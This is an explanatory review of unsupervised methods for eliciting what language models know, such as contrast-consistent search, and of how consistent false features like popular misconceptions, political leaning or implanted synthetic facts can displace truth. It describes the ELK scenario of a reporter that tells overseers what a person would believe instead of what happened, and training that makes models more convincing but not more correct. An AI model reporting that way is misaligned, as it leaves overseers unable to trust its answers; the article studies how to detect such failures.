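# Consistent but false features that displace the truth in unsupervised elicitation of language models

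## Looking for what a model knows without using labels

By learning to predict text, a language model also learns to represent much about the world the text describes. It can still answer a question wrongly when its internal state would support the right answer. For example, it may repeat a misconception that is common in human writing. Unsupervised elicitation tries to recover the better answer without any correct labels for the task. Many of its methods search the model's internal state for a feature (a property of a statement that the model represents) that stands out strongly and takes opposite values for a statement and its denial. Truth is one such feature, but if another such feature stands out more, the method can return that one instead and produce labels that are consistent but wrong.

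### Why human labels fall short

Most training after the prediction stage relies on people, who either write answers for the model to copy or rate its answers so that it can be trained to get higher ratings. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) seeks an alternative to both methods because copying passes on human misconceptions and ratings reward any error that the rater cannot spot. The paper adds that a bigger model probably won't fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that training on erroneous human labels can leave a model less accurate than before, and that training on human ratings can make it more convincing without making it more correct.

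*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the general problem its name. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. If a burglar is going to tamper with the camera, the predicted video may look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to get the video right. The proposed remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions about the predictor's internal state, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Two very different reporters fit that training data. A direct translator reports what happened according to the predictor's internal state, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, but when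 the labellers make mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't cover methods that read the model's internal state, but it doesn't show that they will work either. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that would survive every counterexample they could invent. Burns and colleagues asked the more modest, empirical question of whether truth is easy enough to find in existing models that a simple unsupervised search will find it.

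### Activations and probes

The cleanest place to try this is a base model, one that has only learned to predict text and has had no later training to follow instructions. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are the activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off them, and the usual kind is linear. It multiplies the activation vector a by a vector of weights θ, adds a constant b, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

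p = σ(θ·a + b)

The vector θ defines a direction in activation space, and the probe sorts texts by how far along that direction their activations lie. With correct labels, ordinary logistic regression can find a good θ. The score of a probe trained this way serves as a supervised ceiling for methods that don't use labels.

In this literature, saying that a model "knows" something means little more than that such a probe could succeed. Burns and colleagues point out that, for this to happen, the model must be able to judge the statement and must also do so while reading it. A second family of unsupervised methods, including internal coherence maximization and bootstrapped few-shot prompting, uses the model's prompts and predictions instead of its activations.

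### A contrast pair, step by step

A contrast pair is a yes-or-no question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, and nobody has to label which. The model processes each text separately, and its activations at the last token are called a⁺ for the Yes text and a⁻ for the No text. Every other question in the dataset, such as "Is 22+59=237?", gives a pair of activations in the same way.

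The two texts in a pair share almost everything. They differ in their last word and in their truth, and the last word is a nuisance. A probe that scored every Yes text near 1 and every No text near 0 would be perfectly consistent and perfectly useless. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately. They compute μ⁺, the average of all the Yes activations, and μ⁻, the average of all the No activations, and subtract:

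ã⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺  and  ã⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

Invented numbers make the effect visible. Suppose an activation had only two entries, the first tracking the final word and the second tracking truth.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes (false) | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No (true) | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

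The Yes average is (5, 0) and the No average is (−5, 0), so subtraction wipes out the word and leaves truth standing. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, which matters less.)

The trick needs some questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and some whose correct answer is "No". If "Yes" had been correct for both questions, the Yes average would have been (5, 1), and removing the word would have removed truth too. Canavan and colleagues tested the extremes on grade-school mathematics problems, each with a proposed solution to be judged. As expected from the arithmetic, probes fitted only on correct solutions did much worse than probes fitted on a balanced set. But probes fitted only on incorrect solutions did about as well as the balanced ones or better, so real activations evidently don't follow the table's simple pattern.

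### Two ways to search for the direction

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the main method of Burns and colleagues, trains a linear probe on the normalised pairs. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the Yes text and p⁻ for its output on the No text. The loss for one question has two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The CCS loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all questions. Training adjusts θ and b to make it small.

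The consistency term is based on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies this term exactly, but the confidence term then adds 0.25 to the loss. Outputting 0 for both texts would bring the confidence term to zero, but the consistency term would then be 1. Both terms are zero when the outputs are 1 and 0, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 for consistency and 0.04 for confidence. Burns and colleagues ran the search from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

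In use, the probe's two opinions about a question may not quite agree, so the method averages them:

score = ½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

A score above 0.5 counts as Yes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds its pairs and computes its averaged score this way.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much each term contributes to the accuracy of CCS by removing them one at a time, using activations from Llama-2-7b. On statements that place a city in a country, full CCS reached 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. On film reviews the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. The consistency term alone still did badly when they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means. So the confidence term does more than stop the probe from giving 0.5 for every statement. It also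 draws the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term, which encodes the logical rule that motivated the method, contributes less to its accuracy.

The simpler alternative drops the logic altogether. For each question, subtract the normalised No activation from the normalised Yes activation:

d = ã⁺ − ã⁻

In the toy example this gives (0, 2) for the cats and (0, −2) for the sum. The method then finds the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector w along which they vary most, and sorts the questions by whether w·d is above or below zero. Burns and colleagues reasoned that since the two texts in a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, the largest variation among the differences should have to do with truth. In their tests the method scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. An earlier commentator had pointed out how close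 these scores are, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, took this as a sign that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning.

### Which end means true

Both searches find a direction but not its sign. If w is the direction of greatest variance, so is −w. If a CCS probe is consistent, reversing all its outputs leaves its loss unchanged. Each method therefore splits the questions into two groups without identifying which group's answer is Yes.

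Published evaluations usually use labels to decide which of a probe's two outputs means "true", although the method is supposed to work without them. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both assignments and reported the higher accuracy, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call "truth-disambiguation". Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. This choice adds only one bit of information per test set, but it means that no unsupervised probe in these tables can score below 50%. That gives the probes a small advantage over ordinary prompting, whose answers are not flipped when it scores below chance.

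Burns and colleagues describe in an appendix how to find the probe's sign without labels, though they did not use this method for their results. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different piles. If the piles are sorted by truth, exactly one of these claims is true, so the combined claim "cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false, and whichever pile it lands in is the false pile. The method requires a model that can handle conjunctions, and it does not test the assumption that the piles are sorted by truth.

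### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering film and product reviews, topic classification, textual inference, story completion, common sense and yes-no questions about a passage. They balanced the labels in each dataset, drew 1,000 examples from most of them, and averaged the results over about nine wordings of the prompt. They compared these results with zero-shot prompting, where the model picks the answer it finds more probable, and with a calibrated version, where they shifted the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

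| Method | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| First principal component | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS thus beat calibrated prompting by four points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised ceiling. Its accuracy also varied about half as much across prompt wordings as plain zero-shot accuracy did. That any method of this kind worked was a new finding in 2022. However, most of the gain over calibrated prompting came from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS did slightly worse. Most of the models had also been fine-tuned on labelled data: UnifiedQA and T0 on human-labelled question answering, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by Burns and colleagues,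 on a labelled inference dataset.

They offered several reasons to think that the probe had found something like truth. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, which is evidence against its having learned a quirk of one dataset. CCS also reached 93.7% on those reviews with an untuned DeBERTa and a prompt that made the model's own outputs of little use, compared with 71.6% for the outputs. They also put absurd answers before each question, such as Abraham Lincoln being president in 1955. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's prompted answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

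That last test is weaker evidence than it seems. The absurd prefix barely affected most of the models, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may only reflect an unfamiliar prompt. The transfer result is also inconclusive, because on all ten benchmarks the correct answer is the one an informed person would give. A probe for "what people would say here" would have transferred between tasks just as well.

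The case for interpreting these scores as the discovery of truth therefore depended on the assumption by Burns and colleagues that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". They also claimed that truth is salient, since CCS often did well with very few pairs, sometimes with just one, and the principal-component method found a similar direction without using consistency.

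### When another feature takes truth's place

The first assumption fails if, for example, each question in a dataset comes with a remark that some expert favours Yes or favours No. One text in every contrast pair then agrees with the expert and the other disagrees, so agreement flips across the pair just as truth does. Subtracting the averages does not remove agreement, because the expert's opinion changes from question to question. A probe that tracks agreement will often be wrong if the expert is often wrong, but it can still be as consistent and confident as a probe that tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss alone cannot rule out such probes.

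A feature can displace the truth when it labels the dataset consistently, the model represents it strongly, and it does not line up with correctness. Canavan and colleagues call these salient non-truth features and list human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the likely ones. Benchmarks have labels, so the damage can be measured there as lost accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure could go unnoticed on the questions these methods are meant for, which have no labels.

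The competing feature can also occur in a dataset without anyone planting it. COPA is a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions, each with two possible answers, and Burns and colleagues had used it with UnifiedQA to illustrate how well CCS works. On the same dataset with Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found that the first principal component of the differences scored 54%, barely above chance, while the second scored 71%. They also looked at the examples furthest along the top direction of their own closely related method. Unpleasant answers ("His guests went hungry") were at one end and pleasant ones ("His guests were gracious") at the other, so the direction seemed to follow sentiment. That reading rests on inspecting a subset of examples, but it is consistent with the second component predicting the right answer better than the first.

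"Salience" here means how strongly a model represents a feature in a given dataset, and so how readily an unsupervised method finds it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it independently of the methods it is supposed to explain. When one added feature lowers accuracy more than another, Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that it is more salient. This is a reasonable guess, but using salience to explain the drop in accuracy would then be circular. The variance along a feature's direction is an obvious candidate for a measure, but it depends on where one reads the activations. For the statements about cities, the first principal component scored 99% at the answer word but 51% at the full stop right after it, where the second component scored 97%.

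Schouten and Bloem's method ranks directions by eigenvalue, which measures how strongly a direction contrasts within pairs relative to how much the activations vary anyway. One eigenvalue far above the rest suggests that the dataset isolates a single contrasting feature, and CCS was least reliable on the datasets where the eigenvalues were spread out. However, a dominant eigenvalue does not identify the feature, which could be truth or the expert's opinion.

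## How consistent falsehoods enter training text and survive training

A base model's activations tend to represent a property of a text if that property helps predict later tokens. Truth can help, but so can the author's politics, the mood of a story and the formality of the prose.

### What a text predictor gains

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the gain for truth in an artificial corpus. Each text makes two claims, for example about the capital of France and then about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both contain random answers. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first claim and infer which kind of text it is reading. Without that inference, its best prediction for the second claim puts probability ρ on the correct answer and spreads the rest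 over all possible answers. With it, the model can be certain of the correct answer in a truthful text and spread its probability evenly in the others. When the number of possible answers is very large, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per text. That comes to a full bit when half the texts are truthful, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such texts, a linear truth direction appeared even with 99.9% of them truthful, though only well after the models had memorised the facts.

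The calculation doesn't require the hidden variable to be truth. Suppose the untruthful texts all follow one false doctrine instead of containing random answers. Inferring whether a text follows the doctrine then saves the same H(ρ) bits on the second claim, as long as the doctrine's answer differs from the correct one. Inferring any trait that stays fixed through a document and affects what comes next helps prediction in the same way.

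The evidence that real text works this way is mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and pairs of false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as "false". A test on Llama 3 8B is more relevant. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability the model gave to the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones.

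In this account, "truth" means agreement with most of the training data, so a mistake that most texts repeat will count as true.

### Where the competing features come from

Learning shared misconceptions improves prediction most directly. If most people who write about blood types say that blood type influences personality, a model predicts their texts better by giving that claim a high probability. A general representation of what people tend to say about a subject also improves prediction, because it applies even to topics with little training text.

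An author's position on one political or cultural issue helps to predict their positions on others, their word choice, and which reports they will accept as fact. An author who doubts one vaccine, for example, will probably doubt the next. Representing political leaning therefore helps a model predict text whether or not either side is right. Canavan and colleagues later found that political leaning can override factual correctness in elicitation.

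To predict fiction, interviews and historical writing, a model needs something narrower, the views of one particular person. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a feature in Llama 3.3 70B. For Darwin and other figures, they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. A probe trained to separate the two groups found a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction (the cosine was −0.003). Unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this result shows that the two features are separate but not which is stronger. Training the model on 300 in-character answers did not merge them either. The model then identified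 itself as the character in 98% of checks, but the character's mistaken beliefs moved up by only 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

Sentiment helps a model predict text because moods persist. An opening complaint in a review is usually followed by more, and once a story turns grim, it is likely to stay grim for a few sentences. This may be why pleasant and unpleasant outcomes separated so clearly in the cause-and-effect questions Schouten and Bloem examined.

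Style affects almost every word choice, and length matters because the model must also predict where a text ends. Neither is itself about truth, but style can influence which facts a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, one told in five texts of one style and the other in five texts of another. When the two styles were those of newspapers and novels, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over social media style (60.7%) and good spelling over bad (59.5%). Across the Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

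Li and colleagues traced these preferences to agreement with the majority. They attributed some biographies to invented newspapers and arranged for one group of newspapers to agree with most of the other texts. The model then favoured that group even on new facts, where no other text supported either version. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when both styles had equal support, and reversed when nine texts agreed with the novel for every one that agreed with the newspaper. The models had therefore learned to use style as a sign that a text will agree with the others, which helps as long as the others are right. The experiments cover only further training on synthetic biographies, so they don't show how much the effect matters in ordinary pretraining.

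### Sources that are right or wrong together

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar explanation for how models separate truth from falsehood. Sources that are usually right, though not always, may share a style and a set of beliefs, and a model can group them into what the paper calls a persona. On this view, a direction that seems to track truth may instead track the kind of author who is usually right.

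They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe that read only the question, before Alpaca began to answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 65%, better than guessing. They suggest the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it. They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. Truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, while training on untruthful answers cut them to 9.8%.

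Untruthful training carried over to a second benchmark better than truthful training did. On 83 misconceptions from that benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may also come from a shortcut of answering "no", which is often correct there.

Joshi and colleagues then trained small transformers on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same expression could equal 5 under one and 1 under the other. When some agents were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong, the model expected each agent to be as truthful on an operator it had not seen that agent use. When no group of agents was mostly right about every operator, the model did not generalize this way. It even predicted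 false answers for the most truthful agent on an operator it had not seen that agent use, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

The result most relevant to elicitation is that these arithmetic models computed both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. In a further set of probes on the activations just before the answer, one recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy, and another recovered the false answer with 79% to 96%. Both did far better than probes for an unrelated calculation. The setting is very simple, since every equation begins with a token that names its author. Joshi and colleagues also caution that the features behind a truthful persona in real models may be spurious.

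### One false rule against many different errors

Errors in text can be random or systematic, and the difference matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors are random, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same incorrect rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Nothing in the text marks which solution is right.

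When errors are random, it is misleading to test such a model by counting how often it gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct answer and 5% on each wrong one. The correct answer would then win every comparison, even though the model gives it no more probability than its share of the training text.

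Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculates

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all the wrong answers)

Since each problem appears once in each form, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, the null value expected if training favours neither side. A share above 50% means that the model favours the correct answer. A share below 50% could mean either that it prefers the errors or that it is poor at arithmetic. Small models can be poor at arithmetic even without false training data. In one control with no wrong solutions in the corpus, where the share should be 100%, it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

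When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct answer 59.0% of the probability. It preferred the correct answer in 87.4% of one-against-one comparisons, so most of the apparent preference came from the wrong answers splitting the probability among themselves. The correct answer's share was below 50% in all three smaller models. In a second corpus, where each problem appears only once, the correct answer already had an advantage at 12 million parameters, and its share reached 59.4% at 86 million.

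When the wrong solutions followed one coherent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. These wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average, which raises their probability, but the share was still between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. Training therefore gave the correct answer a modest advantage over scattered errors but no advantage over a systematic error.

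A later experiment suggests that predictability is the reason. Each wrong answer to a multiplication is the correct product plus an offset, and the corpora differ in how the offset is chosen. In the simplest learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which offset to use from a table of ten entries. Krestnikov ran this on a newer model design, with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

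| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Correct share, 474M | Correct share, 3.08B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one fixed rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From a table, by the sum of two last digits | 49.2% | not run |
| From a table, by one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers (control) | 97.2% | 99.0% |

When a model could work out from the problem which wrong answer to expect, the correct answer's share fell to about 43%. The result looked like random error when the choice followed a formula that the model couldn't learn, even though the formula was deterministic. In the learnable case, the correct answer still held 65.1% at 474 million parameters when compared only with the wrong answer that the corpus would have used, so this doesn't show that the false system won. The share was lower overall because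 the model also put probability on the other wrong answers in the list. Krestnikov also could not tell whether the model had moved towards the false answers or had just become less sure of the right one, and the corpora compared did not contain the same problems.

Frequency matters a lot when the errors are systematic. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Comparing solutions in pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Frequency doesn't help random errors in the same way. With four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with 20% based on frequency alone.

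One exception is the first step of an experiment on the complexity of false systems, which used a single false rule built in a different way. The correct answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and more at smaller sizes. So a model can favour the truth over some consistent rules, and Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide this.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov made the stronger argument that the preference for correct answers grows as the false system becomes more complicated to describe. The evidence was that the correct answer's win rate rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 88.3% with ten. But the aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7% over the same range, so the win rate rose because the wrong answers were spread more thinly. Krestnikov later withdrew this claim, along with the claims that coherent errors push the model below chance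 and that the preference for truth appears at every size. Krestnikov now offers compression, which gave the paper its title, only as an interpretation.

Almost all of this evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, and the largest models had two training runs per condition. One check on natural text used Wikipedia paragraphs in which false names consistently replaced the real ones. The original paragraph scored better than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so this check also showed no sign that training filters out consistent falsehoods.

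### Implanted facts in larger models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but added falsehoods to the finished model instead of training one from scratch. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all describing a world in which the fact was true. They then trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news items to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

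They then applied a probe that had learned to separate true from false answers on general knowledge questions. For most of the implanted facts, it classified the false version as true and the real version as false. The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, asking the model to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens hardly changed its answers.

A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B checked whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It found one for most of the false facts but not for the most plausible ones, which were all of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

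These outcomes pose different problems for elicitation. If no linear probe can distinguish an implanted falsehood from a truth, a probe cannot recover the right answer. With a salient non-truth feature, the model still represents the truth, but an unsupervised search finds the other feature instead. The blatant falsehoods are closer to this second case, since the model repeated many of them while its activations still distinguished them from truths. However, Slocum and colleagues warn that the activations may differ for reasons unrelated to disbelief. For instance, their synthetic documents use more words that express surprise than normal web text does.

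The comparison with Krestnikov's experiments is also limited because Slocum and colleagues supplied a great many documents on one side of the question, whereas Krestnikov's main corpora were evenly divided. The results from the larger models add evidence that a coherent body of false text can change both a model's answers and its internal signs of truth, at least when the claim is plausible and the text is plentiful.

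### Questions that people cannot answer

On easy questions, what people believe is mostly true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, since pretraining largely consists of imitating human text.

That overlap should shrink on questions beyond human ability, which are the questions unsupervised elicitation is meant for. People may write down a mistaken belief thousands of times and the correct answer rarely or never. Representing the belief helps a model predict text wherever the belief appears, while representing the truth helps only where the truth leaves some trace in the text, such as a failed forecast or an unexpected measurement. The accepted view is also likely to appear in textbooks and journals, whose style a model may already have learned to treat as a sign of reliability.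 The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described, which reports what a person would believe, would fit such text very well.

Krestnikov's frequency results support this argument, but they also suggest that it depends on errors being consistent. Outnumbering the truth helped a false view when everyone who was wrong was wrong in the same way. If people who cannot answer a question make many different errors, those errors will look more like random ones, and the correct answer may keep more probability than its frequency would suggest. The risk should therefore be greater where a field has settled on one wrong answer than where its members make different errors. Nobody has yet tested this on questions beyond human ability.

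### From surviving training to standing out

A false system can survive training without being more salient than the truth. Krestnikov measured the probability of answers, while CCS and the principal-component method search activations. Two answers can be equally probable even if their features differ in strength in the activations, and even equal strength would not make a search find the false feature first.

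The studies that did examine activations don't settle the matter, because Ravfogel, Joshi, Slocum, Sturgeon and their colleagues all trained their probes with labels. Labels can guide a probe to a feature that accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, but an unsupervised method has no labels to guide it. For Sturgeon's historical figures, the labelled probe found what the character believed, but this result doesn't show whether an unsupervised search would have found that before the truth.

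Krestnikov's main coherent corpus also leaves out falsehoods that are only partly wrong, because its false rule gives the wrong answer to every problem. If a probe has to sort solutions from the correct rule and the false one, "follows the false rule" produces the same two groups as "is correct", with the labels swapped. The search would divide the solutions correctly and could go wrong only in deciding which group is true. A belief system displaces the truth when it agrees with the facts on some questions but not others, as real misconceptions and ideologies do.

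None of these studies directly tested how often such a partly wrong belief system must appear in training text before an unsupervised search returns it instead of the truth. A direct test would train models on text that contains the belief system at different frequencies, then run the search on each model.

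## Why logical consistency does not single out the truth

Burns and colleagues relied on logical consistency to help contrast-consistent search (CCS) find the truth, because they expected few other features to be consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is equally consistent under the CCS loss.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

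Let h be a rule that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question q. The rule could be whether the correct answer is Yes, whether a certain politician would answer Yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. By the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question according to h. The proof simply writes down the probe:

p⁺ = h(q)  and  p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

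Where h is 1, this probe gives the Yes text a score of 1 and the No text a score of 0. Where h is 0, it does the reverse. Putting these scores into the two terms of the loss gives

consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Both terms are squares, so no probe can do better. The answer the probe reports is

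½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) = ½ (h + h) = h

The proof uses no facts about truth or about language models.

A real probe squashes its output, so its scores never quite reach 0 or 1, but the same thing happens with scores of 0.98 and 0.02. As an example, suppose a character answering three questions thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia but is right about everything else. With 1 for Yes and 0 for No, the correct answers are (1, 0, 1), the character's are (0, 0, 1), and three coin tosses happen to give (1, 1, 0). Each cell below gives the score of the Yes text, then that of the No text.

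| Question | Truth | Character's opinion | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Are cats mammals? | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 |
| Consistency term per question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence term per question | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

For Canberra, the truth probe's consistency term is (0.98 − (1 − 0.02))² = 0 and its confidence term is 0.02² = 0.0004. The character's probe swaps the two scores, which changes neither term.

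The three labellings have the same loss because each term of the loss involves only the two texts of a single question. No term depends on both the answer about Canberra and the answer about cats, so flipping the answer to any one question does not change the loss. Three questions have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, all with the same loss, and a thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Changing the answers without changing the loss

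Trained probes are rarely this tidy, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that starts from any probe p, however imperfect. Let f be the labelling the probe currently gives and g any other labelling. Wherever f and g agree, keep the probe's two scores. Wherever they differ, replace each score with one minus itself. In symbols,

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g),  where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or", extended to numbers between 0 and 1. The new probe p′ answers every question according to g and has the same loss as p.

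Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the Yes text and 0.2 to the No text. Averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 gives 0.85, a Yes. Flipping both scores gives 0.1 and 0.8, and averaging 0.1 with 1 − 0.8 gives 0.15, a No. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it is the square of the smaller score, so it is low when a score is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrical version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 before and after the flip.

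The conclusion doesn't depend on that correction. Swapping the two scores, so that the Yes text gets 0.2 and the No text gets 0.9, also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss at 0.05. So for any loss a probe can reach, and any possible labelling, some probe gives that labelling at that loss. A falling loss during training does not by itself show that the labels are getting closer to the truth.

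### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems show only that certain probes exist. CCS trains a linear probe, which may be unable to produce a given labelling, and training may not find that labelling even when the probe can produce it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and write that the probe CCS finds depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever in the prompt, the model or the training procedure makes some solutions easier to reach than others. The theorems therefore show that the logical rule in CCS's loss can't fully explain its successes, but they don't prove that CCS fails.

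A linear probe can often fit almost any labelling of the training questions, whether or not the labels are true. Subtracting the averages forces the probe's raw scores (before the constant and the squashing) to average zero over the Yes texts, and likewise over the No texts. If the activation vectors have no other linear dependence, a probe can match any raw scores that satisfy those two conditions. It can then fit every labelling except "all Yes" and "all No", with a loss as close to zero as desired. This requires vectors with about twice as many entries as there are questions. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, enough for about 2,000 questions, and Burns and colleagues used 1,000 examples from most of their datasets.

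Labellings that are nearly all Yes remain possible too. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, described how the normalisation step could fail to rule them out. Suppose one entry of the activations is +1 for Yes texts and −1 for No texts, except that the sign is reversed 10% of the time. Subtracting the Yes texts' average of 0.8 leaves 0.2 for the ordinary Yes texts and −1.8 for the exceptions, so the sign still matches the text's last word 90% of the time. Burns told Huben by email that, in practice, the method didn't seem to find odd features of this kind, and Huben was satisfied with that answer.

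A probe also has to label new questions. Labelling the training questions by coin toss gives no guidance on new ones, whereas a feature that the model represents can carry over to them. Checking the loss on new questions should therefore rule out the coin-toss labelling, but it would not rule out the character's opinion if the model represents that opinion.

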